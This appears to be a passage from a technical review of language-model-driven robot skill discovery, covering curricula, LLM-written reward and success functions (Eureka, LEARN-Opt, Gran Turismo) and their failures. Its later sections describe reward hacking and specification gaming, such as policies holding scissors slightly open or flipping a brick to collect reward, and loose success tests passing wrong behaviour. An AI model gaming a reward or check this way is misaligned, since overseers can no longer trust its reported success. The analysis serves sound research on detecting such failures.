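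Splitting a task into steps is not enough if each step is still too hard. *LEACL* (Heravi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated arm that received a reward only for completing a step. Even when people split the tasks, the robot never succeeded on three of the five and succeeded only 12% and 8% of the time on the others. LEACL has a language model also write easier and harder versions of each step, for instance by varying how far a drawer has to open, and order them by difficulty. This raised the success rates to between 61% and 99.8%. Sequences designed by human experts did better on three of the five tasks, though the experts needed several attempts to design them. Their largest lead was on turning on a stove and putting a pot on it, where their sequence reached 80% and LEACL's reached 61%.

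ASD's own evidence about difficulty is thin, since its list of earlier tasks records only whether each one was completed or failed. Research on automatic curricula uses a finer measure called *learning progress*, which is the change in the success rate on a task over a period of practice:

LP(m) = P_now(m) − P_before(m)

Here P(m) is the probability of succeeding at task m. Progress near zero means that the robot has either mastered the task or still finds it too hard, so it is better off practising a different one. OMNI combines learning progress with a language model's judgement of which tasks are interesting, because progress alone doesn't distinguish a worthwhile task from a trivial variation that the robot is also improving at. In its successor, OMNI-EPIC, the model also writes code for new practice environments.

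Measuring progress directly requires trying every task repeatedly, which is impractical with thousands of tasks. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to predict progress instead. The model estimates the chance of success from the text of a goal, and the system compares this estimate with one from an older copy of the model. Similar goals get similar estimates, so an attempt to grow one plant also updates the estimates for plants the system has never tried to grow.

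MAGELLAN was tested in a text game with 25,000 goals, 80% of which were impossible, such as growing a lion in a scene without water. It was the only method to reach a 90% success rate in every category of possible goals without help from experts. A simpler method learned faster when experts had sorted the goals, mainly because all the impossible ones were in a single group that it could skip. So a simple filter for impossible tasks can help more than a sophisticated forecast, which is a reason to check preconditions first.

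### Predicting what will be useful later

Learning progress leaves out the fourth condition, as Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, show. In simplified form, they break down the value of practising task m next as follows:

value(m) = w(m)·ΔP(m) + Σ w(m′)·ΔP(m′) + F(m)

The weight w is the importance of a task, and ΔP is the expected change in its success rate from this practice. The sum runs over all the other tasks, which may also improve. F(m) is the progress that later practice can make because the robot has learned m. Methods based on learning progress count only the first term. Most of the value of learning to pick up a cube may lie in F, since placing and stacking both depend on that skill.

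Nobody can compute F exactly, so before training the system asks a language model to estimate how much each task would help with each of the others. The system adds up these benefits, giving less weight to indirect ones and none to tasks the learner has already mastered. The model also lists the skills that would show a task is ready for practice. For instance, being able to collect 32 pieces of wood suggests that the learner is ready to try collecting 64.

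Pappalardo and colleagues tested this in Craftax with 256 goals. When only one goal mattered, adding the language model's advice to learning progress raised the final success rate from 2% to 44% for reaching the dungeon, from 0% to 17% for collecting 64 wood and from 0% to 79% for placing a furnace. Most of the gain came from the estimates of later usefulness. Practising only the target goal gave 0% in every case. When all 256 goals counted equally, the advice sped up early learning but made little difference by the end, unless the learner could reuse its behaviour for one goal while pursuing another.

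That exception is relevant to ASD, which stores its skills separately and can chain them. But its results contain little evidence that the skills are useful later. Both quests reuse the skill of picking up cube A, and Zhao and colleagues did not report a harder task that needed any of the other 16 skills.

### Do human-like proposals narrow what a robot discovers?

None of ASD's 24 proposed tasks has the robot throw an object, turn one over or use one as a tool to move another. This is partly because the prompt asks for simple tasks with few objects. A language model also draws on what people write, and they rarely write about the unusual things a seven-jointed arm could do with a plate.

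SCALAR shows a drawback of learning only the tasks a goal requires. Its player entered the dungeon less often than players trained with ordinary reinforcement learning (58% against 87% with a simple network, and 85% against 97% with one that has a memory). The language model's plan left out fighting zombies and skeletons because reaching the dungeon doesn't require killing them. The other players were rewarded for every achievement in the game, so they learned to fight and survived more often. The focused approach still did better at reaching the Gnomish Mines, a deeper level, which SCALAR's player reached in 9% of episodes and players trained with the ordinary methods never reached.

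In Pappalardo and colleagues' test with equal weights, about 94% of the goals reached with the language model's advice were also reached without it, and vice versa. So the advice did not noticeably narrow what the player learned. But people wrote the whole list of goals, so the experiment could not show whether a language model would have failed to think of some of them.

It is reasonable to accept some narrowing, because the human knowledge that limits the proposals also keeps them meaningful. A skill with an ordinary name is also easy to use, since a person can ask for it and a planner can include it in a sequence. A robot meant to clear tables on request loses little if it never learns an unusual way to spin a plate. The loss could be larger for a robot whose body is very unlike a person's, because the best way for it to move an object may be one that nobody has described.

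The dungeon result suggests keeping some practice outside the plan even when the goal is fixed. Pappalardo and colleagues and Gaven and colleagues both reserve 10% to 20% of practice for goals drawn at random. ASD reserves none. Drawing goals at random from its own list would not add much variety, but a method such as CSD, which rewards changes the robot cannot yet make reliably, could look in that time for skills the language model did not propose.

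## How does a language model write a reward function and improve it?

Reading the code of a reward function is a poor way to find out whether it will teach a robot to lift a cube. The reliable way is to train a policy on it and see what the policy does. This turns reward writing into a search. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, adapted an older definition of the problem to reward functions written as code, and later work usually writes it as

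r* = argmax F(A(r)), over all r in R

R is the set of possible reward functions, and A(r) is the policy that the training algorithm A produces from the reward function r. The fitness F measures how well a finished policy does the task. The solution r* is the reward function whose policy has the highest fitness. In ASD, the fitness is the success rate measured by the language model's own success function.

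The language model searches for an r that leads to a high F, and for each r it tries, reinforcement learning searches for a policy that maximises r. The language model's search is slow because each value of F requires a full training run. The result also depends on A, since a reward function that works well with one algorithm or group of settings can fail with another.

### Why a robot needs more than a yes or no

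If F already measures what people want, it may seem odd not to train on it directly. A small reward function for lifting a cube shows the difficulty:

r = e^(−10d) + 2c + 20h

Here d is the distance from the gripper to the cube in metres, c is 1 if the fingers hold the cube and 0 otherwise, and h is the height of the cube above the table in metres, capped at 0.1. The success function returns yes once h reaches 0.1. The table compares two moments in an attempt.

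| State | Distance term | Grasp term | Height term | Reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper 20 cm from the cube | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | no |
| Cube in the gripper, 4 cm up | 1.00 | 2 | 0.80 | 3.80 | no |

The second state is most of the way to success, but the success function returns the same value for both. Training improves a policy by making the actions that led to better results more likely. An untrained arm almost never lifts a cube ten centimetres by accident, so if success were the only reward, nearly every attempt would score zero and training would have no better attempts to reinforce. With the graded reward, moving from 20 to 10 centimetres away from the cube raises the score from 0.14 to 0.37.

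The weights matter as much as the terms. Suppose the reward is written as if height were in centimetres when it is in metres, so height gets a weight of 0.2 instead of 20. Raising the cube all the way then adds only 0.02 a step, while dropping it loses the 2 points for the grasp. A policy can score very well by gripping the cube and leaving it on the table. The code looks sensible, and the mistake shows up only in training, where the height term stays close to zero.

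People usually find such mistakes by trial and error. Ma, Liang and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards this way, and 89% said the results were not optimal.

### Filling in a template

The first systems gave the language model little freedom. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, used GPT-4 in two steps. In the first step, the model turns a request such as "stand on your hind legs" into a description of the motion by filling in a template, with blanks for things like the height of the body or the position of a foot. In the second, it translates the description into calls to a fixed set of reward terms. The reward has the form

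R = −Σ wᵢ · n(xᵢ − ψᵢ)

in the simplest case, where xᵢ is a measured quantity such as the height of the body, ψᵢ is its target, n turns the gap into a number that is never negative, and wᵢ is a weight. If the body is 0.3 metres up, the target is 0.5 and the weight is 2, this term contributes −0.4. The language model chooses the targets and weights, but people have written the terms.

A planning program simulates possible movements a short time ahead, carries out the start of the best one and plans again. Because this requires no policy training, a user can see the result immediately and ask for a correction. Yu and colleagues report that the system reliably handled 90% of 17 simulated tasks for a four-legged robot and an arm with a five-fingered hand, compared with 50% for a system that wrote programs from ready-made movement commands.

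The fixed terms limit what the reward can express. Ma, Liang and colleagues adapted the method to reinforcement learning and tested it on pouring from a kettle into a bucket. The method produced six terms, all rewarding bringing one thing close to another, such as the right palm to the kettle handle. The trained policy succeeded 7% of the time. This result partly reflects the researchers' choices, because they had to design the template and terms for the test, although they based the terms on the expert-written rewards where they could.

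*Text2Reward* (2023) dropped the template and had the model write the reward as an ordinary program. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the resulting policies learned about as well and as fast as policies trained on expert-written rewards, or better. People could then watch a policy and describe what was wrong, and the model revised the code. According to *DrS* (2024), which proposes learning rewards from related tasks instead, Text2Reward still needs the task's source code and a collection of instructions paired with reward code for the model to use as examples.

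### Eureka

Eureka combines free-form code with an automatic search, and ASD's basic loop comes from it. GPT-4 receives a task description, from one sentence to a short paragraph long, and the part of the simulator's source code that lists what the robot can observe, which gives the names of the available variables. A script removes the rest of the source code, partly to save money and partly to keep the inner workings of a particular simulator out of the prompt. The prompt contains general advice on writing rewards but no sample rewards for the task.

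Eureka has the model write 16 reward functions independently, so that at least one is likely to run. If each had an 80% chance of crashing, the chance of all 16 crashing would be 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%. In every environment that Ma, Liang and colleagues tested, at least one of the first 16 ran. Eureka then trains a policy on each working function, measures the policy's fitness and keeps the best function. It returns that function to the model with a report on the training, and the model writes 16 variations. A search has five such rounds, and Ma, Liang and colleagues ran five separate searches per task, for a total of 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 reward functions.

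The report, which they call *reward reflection*, is the most distinctive part. Each reward function has to return its terms separately as well as their sum. During training, the program records every term and the fitness at regular intervals, and puts these numbers into the next prompt with advice on how to read them:

- If the success rate stays near zero, rewrite the whole function.
- If a term hardly changes, the robot is not learning to improve it, so rescale, rewrite or remove it.
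- If one term is much larger than the others, scale it down.

For the cube reward with the mistaken weight, the report would show that the height term stays near zero while the grasp term is near 2. The fitness score alone would show that the robot keeps failing, but not why.

Ma, Liang and colleagues print a series of reward function revisions for a robot hand that has to turn an object. The model first made the rotation term more sensitive. It then replaced a term that rewarded greater distance between the fingertips and the object with one that grows as the fingers approach. Finally, it added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. As printed, this penalty is largest just above the speed limit and almost disappears at higher speeds, which is almost certainly unintended. The model doesn't have to get every line right, because the search selects reward functions by the fitness of the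 policies they produce.

#### The comparison with experts

Eureka was tested on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks came from a general collection and included making a humanoid run, while the other 20 involved two robot hands, in tasks such as opening scissors. Each task came with a reward function written by the researchers who designed it. Eureka outperformed these reward functions on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The improvement is measured on a scale where 0 is the result of training on the fitness directly and 1 is the result of training on the researchers' reward function. Each task's score is capped at 3 to limit the influence of a few very large gains on the average.

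The 83% figure seems to include ties. It corresponds to 24 of 29 tasks, and elsewhere in the paper Ma, Liang and colleagues count nine general and 15 two-handed tasks on which Eureka exceeded *or matched* the experts. The figure also describes the best of five searches for each task. Eureka selected among hundreds of reward functions using the same fitness measure that later decided the comparison, whereas the experts wrote one function each, probably after far fewer attempts. However, the training settings had been tuned for the expert rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. The result shows that a language model with a large training budget can match expert rewards, but not that it understands reward design as well as an expert does.

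Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the expert rewards, and the correlation was lower on harder tasks. When the search started from an expert's reward, the result beat both that reward and the one Eureka wrote from scratch on all the tasks tried. Ma, Liang and colleagues suggest that people know which variables matter but are less good at combining them.

Eureka also trained a simulated hand to spin a pen, which nobody had managed before. With the same reward function in both stages, the hand first learned to turn the pen to random positions, then practised the sequence of positions that makes up a spin. A policy that practised the spin from scratch did not complete one turn. A later system, DrEureka, extends the approach to preparing policies for real robots.

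#### Which parts matter

Ma, Liang and colleagues tested Eureka by removing one part at a time. To measure the value of revision, they had the model write 32 reward functions at once and compared the best of them with the best after two rounds of 16. The two rounds did better on both collections of tasks, so revising with feedback helped more than writing extra functions at the start. When they reduced the feedback report to the fitness alone, the average score on the nine general tasks fell by 28.6%, with the largest losses for robots with many joints.

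Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 lowered Eureka's scores, but the rewards still matched or beat the experts' on most of the general tasks. This supports Zhao and colleagues' use of a cheap model from the same family in ASD. But ASD trains only nine policies a round, and it lacks an input that people provide to Eureka.

#### The fitness comes from people

Each of the 29 tasks in Eureka comes with a fitness function that people wrote. For opening a cabinet, the function checks whether the door has moved past 0.39. For running, it measures how much closer the robot has come to a distant target. Eureka has no access to the function's code, but it can get the score of any policy it has trained, and every selection depends on that score.

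People have already decided much of what counts as success in the fitness function for stacking two blocks. It requires each block to be within seven centimetres of its target and a vertical distance to be under three centimetres. This gives the search a definite goal, but it doesn't require the robot to let go, the point that left ASD's stacking result in doubt.

Even a fitness function written by people can leave out things they care about. The one for the humanoid only rewards running fast. In a separate experiment, people watched the robot, and their comments in everyday language replaced the automatic report. The new policy ran a little slower but more steadily, and a large majority of the 20 students who compared videos preferred it.

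A newly invented task comes with no fitness at all, and more recent systems have tried several ways of supplying one without a person.

### Having the model write the fitness too

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, which has the language model write the fitness measure as well as the reward. The model gets a description in words of the robot, its sensors and the goal, but no source code. It writes eight reward functions, and LEARN-Opt trains a policy on each and records what the robot does. One copy of the model then proposes a way to measure whether the robot is achieving the goal, and another turns it into code that ranks the policies. LEARN-Opt does these two steps three times to get three independent rankings, then picks the reward function with the most first places. It uses the same three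 ranking programs in all later rounds.

In ASD, each of the three success functions evaluates only its own group of reward functions, whereas in LEARN-Opt two success functions can outvote a bad third. Voting helps only if the functions make different mistakes, which is uncertain when the same model has written all three from the same description.

Cardenoso and Caarls compared LEARN-Opt with Eureka and with the reward functions that come with the simulator. They ran ten searches per task with each system, and each search had five rounds of eight candidates. They then retrained a policy four times on the winning reward function from each search, with new random starting conditions. The table shows the best and the average of the ten winners.

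| Task and measure | Simulator's reward | Eureka, best / average | LEARN-Opt, best / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole: squared error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 4.52 / 5.02 | 3.40 / 5.59 |
| Hovering: distance from the target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.34 / 0.54 | 0.39 / 0.75 |
| Four-legged "ant": forward speed (higher is better) | 7.04 | 7.82 / 5.55 | 8.07 / 5.30 |
| Humanoid: forward speed (higher is better) | 5.79 | 5.90 / 3.99 | 5.42 / 4.46 |
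| Opening a cabinet: share of time open (higher is better) | 0.36 | 0.26 / 0.07 | 0.52 / 0.15 |

The best LEARN-Opt rewards beat the simulator's on four of the five tasks, though several of the differences are within the margin of error. On average, both systems' rewards do worse than the simulator's on all five tasks. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that the average candidate fails and that one should run the search many times. Each candidate in this average was already the best from a search with about 40 training runs.

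This fits the Eureka results better than it may seem, because those came from the best of five searches. Cardenoso and Caarls also used a small, cheap model, GPT-4.1 nano, and half as many candidates per round as Eureka.

Advice to repeat the search is harder to follow on a new task. Cardenoso and Caarls picked the best of the ten winners with measures they had defined, such as forward speed. A robot that has just invented its task has no such measure to reliably identify the best of ten reward functions, so its result will probably be closer to the average than to the best. When Cardenoso and Caarls let LEARN-Opt use their measures during the search, the average for the ant rose from 5.30 to 7.01, about the level of the simulator's reward, and the average hovering error fell from 0.75 to 0.46. The measures made almost no difference for the cabinet.

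The descriptions also contain more guidance than "only natural language" suggests. The pole description defines upright as an angle of zero, which is nearly the fitness function. Cardenoso and Caarls wrote the descriptions partly from the simulator's source code.

### Choosing by comparison in Gran Turismo

Some goals are hard to express as a formula. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), a different group from Eureka's, asked for a driver in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They had a vision-language model compare policies in pairs rather than score each one.

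In each round, GPT-4o writes ten reward functions and a filter picks five for training. GPT-4.1 then receives video and numerical driving data for two of the resulting drivers at a time and chooses the better one. Five drivers make ten pairs. A standard statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the choices into a ranking by giving each driver a strength b such that

P(i beats j) = e^(bᵢ) / (e^(bᵢ) + e^(bⱼ))

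A person watches the top-ranked driver and writes comments for the next round. After four rounds, the last winning reward function is used to train a driver for the full training time.

The filter is meant to save training runs by checking how well a new reward function agrees with earlier choices between two recorded drives. For each choice, it calculates the reward both drives would have earned and checks whether the chosen drive earns more. A function that agrees with 8 of 10 choices scores 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. But Ma, Subramanian and colleagues found that this score predicted the later ranking clearly better than chance only after about 100 choices. A search collects ten per round, so the filter probably contributed little.

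They compared the final drivers with GT Sophy, a superhuman driver trained with a reward function that experts had refined over a long time. A driver counted as valid if it spent no more time touching other cars or driving off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy drivers. The table gives the results for ten complete searches with each version.

| Version | Valid drivers | Better than GT Sophy |
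|---|---|---|
| Five policies a round, comments from a person | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One policy a round, comments from a person | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five policies a round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Training several policies and letting the model choose among them helped, but a person's comments helped more. Without a person, most drivers broke the limits on collisions or leaving the track, and the rewards tended to get worse over the rounds. ASD relies on GPT-4V's descriptions at this step, which makes it similar to the weakest version here.

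GPT-4.1's comparisons were fairly good. It agreed with people who knew the game 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and the people agreed with one another 79% of the time. It still reached 71% with the driving data alone, but only 63% with video alone, so it relied mostly on the driving data and the video added little.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues also found that once they adjusted the weights, the reward functions correlated almost perfectly with one of the best ones. The language model had been writing much the same terms each time, and good rewards differed from bad ones mainly in how they weighted those terms.

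### Keeping many solutions

Most of these searches end with a single reward function. Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026), in *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, look for many ways to do the same task. A robot that knows only one way to grasp a mug will fail if something blocks that grasp or if a person asks it to use the handle instead.

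Their system has GPT-4o write one success function, three fitness functions and a set of measures that describe how a motion does the task. To define the measures, the model lists four moments, such as the first contact between gripper and mug, and four quantities, such as the position of the gripper. Pairing each moment with each quantity gives 16 measures. Each measure defines a grid in which every cell stands for a different way of moving, and the program keeps the best motion it has found for each cell. It creates new motions by making small random changes to stored ones, prioritizing those that succeed. After a short trial with each fitness function, it continues with the one that has produced the most successes.

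DIAYN also encouraged variety, but without tying it to a task. In this method, a motion must pass the success function as well as differ from the others. Garrabé and colleagues agree with Zhao and colleagues that success is relatively easy to define, and they have the model write only one success function.

The system was tested on four simulated tasks, with five runs of each method and the same number of attempts per run. An expert-written success function checked the results. The successful motions were then sorted by another expert-written measure, such as where the mug ended up, to see how much they differed. The table gives the average number of distinct solutions.

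| Task | 16 measures from the language model | One measure from the language model | One measure from an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a mug | 376 | 141 | 6 |
| Open a drawer | 334 | 97 | 113 |
| Turn on a hot tap | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Slide a mug | 141 | 138 | 110 |

The advantage is large for the two hard tasks and small or absent for the easy ones. The results look better when measured by the total number of successful motions. For sliding the mug, the system found 85,518 successful motions, but they led to only 141 distinct end positions. The results also vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about half the average for grasping and for the drawer.

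The expert's measure did badly at grasping because it records where the gripper first touches the mug, and most early motions never touch it. This leaves the search with few motions to build on. A measure such as the gripper's starting position is less informative about grasping, but it quickly fills up with motions the search can use. With several measures, the system doesn't have to find a single one that is both informative and quick to fill.

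These results are for much simpler behaviour than ASD's. Garrabé and colleagues don't train policies. In each "motion", the robot takes a starting pose, closes its gripper and moves in a straight line, always at least slightly upwards, without reacting to what happens on the way. This is enough to pick up a mug but not to put it down. The idea could still be useful for ASD, which stores several policies for a task but does nothing to ensure that they differ.

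### What the search costs

Training runs are the main cost of all the methods that train policies, and the number varies widely.

| Method | Source of the fitness | Policies trained per task |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | People | 400 (5 searches × 5 rounds × 16) |
| LEARN-Opt | Language model | about 400 (10 searches × 5 rounds × 8) |
| ASD | Language model | 27 (3 rounds × 9) |
| Gran Turismo | Pairwise choices by a vision-language model | 20 (4 rounds × 5), plus the final training |

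Training time varies widely. In Gran Turismo, training GT Sophy takes about ten days on one A100 graphics card and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The runs during the search are a fifth as long, so 20 of them take about 40 days on the same equipment. One of ASD's runs takes 80 minutes on a consumer card. A Eureka search took less than a day on eight A100s. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which tries to avoid the search by learning beforehand which reward terms affect success, puts one round at about an hour on eight newer cards.

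Published comparisons don't always give Eureka the same budget. *MLREF* (2026), a method that reuses pieces of reward code, trains 3 × 9 × 3 = 81 policies and describes this as comparable to Eureka's budget. One Eureka search does have 80 candidates, but the original results used five searches. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) ran a version of Eureka with a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra, but with only two rounds of two candidates. The model also had to build the simulated task and the test of success first. A weak result for "Eureka" in such a comparison may therefore be due more to the budget than to the method.

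*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) skips training altogether. The language model writes the robot's control program directly and revises it after each trial. This takes much less computation, but according to the paper, peak performance will probably be lower on tasks that benefit from extensive practice.

The most careful comparison so far is *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which rebuilt 14 methods in one program and tested six of them with equal numbers of training runs. In one round of Eureka on a button-pressing task, all eight reward functions ran without errors, but the resulting success rates ranged from 0% to 89%, which shows why it matters to sample several. Across the four collections of tasks, REvolve performed best overall, and the others performed similarly. Later rounds brought smaller and smaller gains, probably because the model mostly adjusted weights and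 rarely changed the structure of the reward.

The same study switched 30 design choices on and off, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that earned the most reward during training, which need not be the last one;
- giving the language model a summary of the training results;
- showing it the last four exchanges, where Eureka shows only the latest;
- choosing reward functions by measured success at the task.

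The last of these confirms that a good fitness measure helps, but going without one may hurt results less than the LEARN-Opt averages suggest. The researchers combined a few simple design choices into a method that never uses the true score during a search. Instead, a vision-language model rates the robot's progress from simulator images and numerical data. With 40 training runs per search, this method ranked above every earlier method that uses the true score, except REvolve. Replacing only the visual rating with a measured score produced the best method of all. The researchers had used true scores on four tasks to decide which choices to combine, but the ranking stayed the same when they left those tasks out.

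## What goes wrong when the reward or success code is mistaken?

The code that a language model writes for a robot can be faulty in three ways, which differ mainly in how easy they are to notice. Code that doesn't run produces an error message. A reward function that runs but doesn't teach the robot the task results in a low success rate. A success function that accepts the wrong behaviour gives no such sign, because the system uses that function to calculate the success rate, so the robot appears to be doing well.

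### Code that does not run

A training run that crashes wastes computing time, but it can't add a false skill to the library because it leaves no policy to accept. Crashes do leave fewer policies to choose from. Zhao reports that when ASD tried to learn "Close the drawer with cube A inside", runtime errors stopped 96% of the training runs in the first generation and 83% in each of the next two, leaving only one policy to select in each generation.

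The 500 lines of gibberish from GPT-4o would also have failed the syntax check. The sensible lines before them are more worrying. GPT-4o was writing a test for whether cube A is in the drawer. The test requires the drawer to be open by more than three centimetres and the cube to be within 15 centimetres of the drawer handle in one horizontal direction and within 30 in the other. A cube on the table just in front of the open drawer could meet these conditions, so the test also needed to check the cube's height. GPT-4o started that check on the next line, but the text turned to nonsense partway through. If the model had left the line out, the code would have run and accepted a cube that was never in the drawer.

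### Reward functions that lead somewhere else

People made such mistakes long before language models wrote rewards. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. At each time step, the arm received a reward of 0.125 if its fingers were around the brick, 0.25 if it had grasped the brick and 1 if it had stacked it. The brick counted as grasped once it was three centimetres above the table, "which is only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

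That assumption was wrong for one version of the reward, which measured height from the wrong point on the brick. The arm collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. DeepMind (2020) later explained that the point was on the brick's underside, which ends up on top when the brick is upside down, and described the reward as depending on the underside's height. A reply in the comments on *Specification gaming*, a copy of the article on the forum LessWrong, corrects that description, saying that the arm received a fixed reward once the underside was more than three centimetres up. Any way of raising the underside that far therefore earned the same reward as a proper grasp.

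Popov and colleagues also describe an arm that grasped the brick but did not stack it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Holding the brick for a whole episode of 150 steps earns at most 150 × 0.25 = 37.5, while stacking it by step 50 earns 100 over the remaining steps. But a policy that improves through small changes would first have to lose the grasping reward. ASD's stacking policies may have got stuck holding the cube in the air for the same reason.

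People could fix both problems because they had a separate measure of whether the bricks were stacked and could watch the arm. Trained with a revised reward and some episodes that started partway through the task, the final policy stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

There is a known way to reward partial progress without making it profitable to stop halfway. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that adding a term of the following form never changes which policy is best:

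F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before an action, s′ is the state after it, and Φ is any function that rates how promising a state is. Over an episode, these bonuses cancel out except for the terms from the first and last states. The robot gets a bonus once for grasping the brick, loses that bonus if it drops the brick, and gets nothing more for holding on.

Language models usually write rewards that the robot can collect again at every step, such as ASD's 10 points for each step in which the cube is more than six centimetres up. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its generated rewards also generally lack the safe form. Adding terms to guide the robot is therefore risky because, as the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out, each one gives the policy something new to exploit.

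Yang and colleagues give two examples of faulty reward terms written by a language model, both for a pair of simulated hands. The first task was to open a pair of scissors, and the model included a term that gave a reward for the scissors being open. The policy held them slightly open and kept collecting the reward without completing the task. This is reward hacking, in which a robot earns a high reward without doing what people intended.

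The second task was to lift a pot, and the model rewarded the pot's upward speed. This has some logic, since upward speed added up over time gives the height gained. But the speed at any one moment fluctuates as the hands touch and shift the pot, and Yang and colleagues argue that this noise ruined the learning. Both the reward and the success rate stayed close to zero.

Eureka and a later method, URDP, were compared on 20 two-handed tasks. Of the reward functions Eureka produced, 21.2% led to no useful learning and 10.4% led to reward hacking. URDP, which also tunes the reward weights automatically, reduced these figures to 12.6% and 4.7%. With both methods, a lack of useful learning was at least twice as common as reward hacking. The tasks came with human-written measures of success, so a search could discard reward functions with either problem.

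### Removing terms that do not affect success

Yang and colleagues' remedy, the Causal Reward World Model, finds out beforehand which reward terms make a difference. It works in four steps:

1. Eureka and URDP supply about 140 reward functions for 14 tasks. The researchers give equivalent terms the same name, so that the position of the scissors and the position of the pot both become "object position".
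2. They train policies with 30 different sets of weights for each reward function, or 4,200 policies in all, and record how well each one does the task.
3. A pretrained statistical model estimates from these results which terms influence one another and the final score. A further training stage corrects the estimates using step-by-step recordings, so that a brief event such as a ball hitting a palm is not mistaken for a lasting connection.
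4. For a new task, the language model receives the remaining connections as a table. It must give a weight of zero to any term that has no path to the score.

On six held-out tasks, the resulting policies had an average success rate of 85% without any revision of the rewards. The rate for lifting the pot was 87%, compared with almost zero when the language model wrote rewards without the table. This matched URDP and beat Eureka, although both revised their rewards over several rounds.

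In the most informative comparison, connections that the language model had guessed from the task description replaced the measured ones, and the average success rate dropped to 9%. The benefit therefore comes from the evidence of the 4,200 training runs, not from asking the model to think about causes.

Collecting that evidence took about 50 hours on eight data-centre graphics cards, while a round of revision takes about one hour. Eureka needed four such rounds per task, so collecting the evidence saves time overall only after about a dozen new tasks. Even then, the language model writes 16 reward functions for each task, and someone has to train policies to find out how good they are.

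The method can only handle quantities in its list of terms, which doesn't cover liquids or soft objects, for example. It also seems poorly suited to the scissors problem, although Yang and colleagues present this as a success. How far the scissors are open clearly matters for opening them. The fault lies in rewarding a slight opening at every step, and a table of which terms matter doesn't show the language model how to turn a term into a reward.

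More fundamentally, the method relies on the score being right. If the score counted slightly open scissors as a success, holding them slightly open would have a strong causal link to the score, and the method would recommend rewarding it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* reports a related limit with diagnostic checks, a remedy that needs fewer resources and flags bad rewards while the model revises them. The checks rely on success rates, and they raised false alarms on locomotion tasks, which have no yes-or-no criterion for success.

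The real-robot evidence is limited too, because Yang and colleagues didn't train a real robot with their rewards. They used the rewards to score recordings of a robot that people controlled remotely, with 25 successes and 25 failures for each of three tasks. When a success was paired with a failure, the success received the higher reward about 96% of the time, compared with 54% for rewards written without the table.

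### A success function that accepts the wrong thing

In ASD, the score itself comes from a language model. Suppose it writes the following test for picking up a cube:

success = [h > 0.06]

where h is the height of the cube's centre in metres. If the cube is five centimetres wide, its centre is 2.5 centimetres up when it lies on the table, so the test looks reasonable. But it accepts several behaviours that nobody would call picking up a cube.

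| What the robot does | What the test should also check |
|---|---|
| Flicks the cube into the air | The cube stays up |
| Presses the cube against the drawer front and drags it upwards | The cube is between the fingers |
| Balances the cube on top of the closed gripper | The cube is between the fingers |
| Knocks the cube on top of the other cube | Nothing but the gripper supports the cube |

The flick works because ASD runs the test after every time step and can end the episode the first time the test passes, so one step above the threshold is enough. The last condition is hard to check on ASD's table because it has no contact sensing.

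Extra conditions can also make the code reject real successes. A rule that the fingers must be less than two centimetres apart may suit a small cube, but it would reject a good grasp of a wider object.

The faulty test that ASD actually generated for cube A was even looser. According to its comment, it determines whether the gripper is closed around the cube. The code, which Zhao prints in full, checks only that the gripper is less than one centimetre open, so a robot can pass by closing an empty gripper. If the cube holds the fingers at least a centimetre apart, the test also rejects every real grasp.

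The correct test requires a gripper opening of less than two centimetres and a cube height of more than 20. But it also mistakenly multiplies the result by one minus the drawer opening, although the drawer has nothing to do with the task. With the drawer open by ten centimetres, a success would count as 0.9. This did no harm because the drawer starts closed.

Readers can't tell from the success rate which kind of test produced it. The table compares the selected policies' average success rate, measured by their own success functions, with the number that a person confirmed.

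| Task | Success rate | Confirmed by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Reach cube A | about 90% | 6 of 6 |
| Align the gripper with the drawer handle | 1% | 3 of 4 |
| Stack cube A on cube B | 75–81% | 0 of 55 |
| Close the drawer with cube A inside | 99% | 0 of 3 |

The last task has the highest success rate but no real successes. The robot has to open the drawer, put the cube in and close the drawer, but ASD never learned to put the cube in. The drawer starts closed, so half of the goal is met before the robot moves, and the test for the other half must have been very loose. GPT-4V rejected all three policies. Aligning the gripper had a success rate of 1%, but most of the skills learned for it were genuine.

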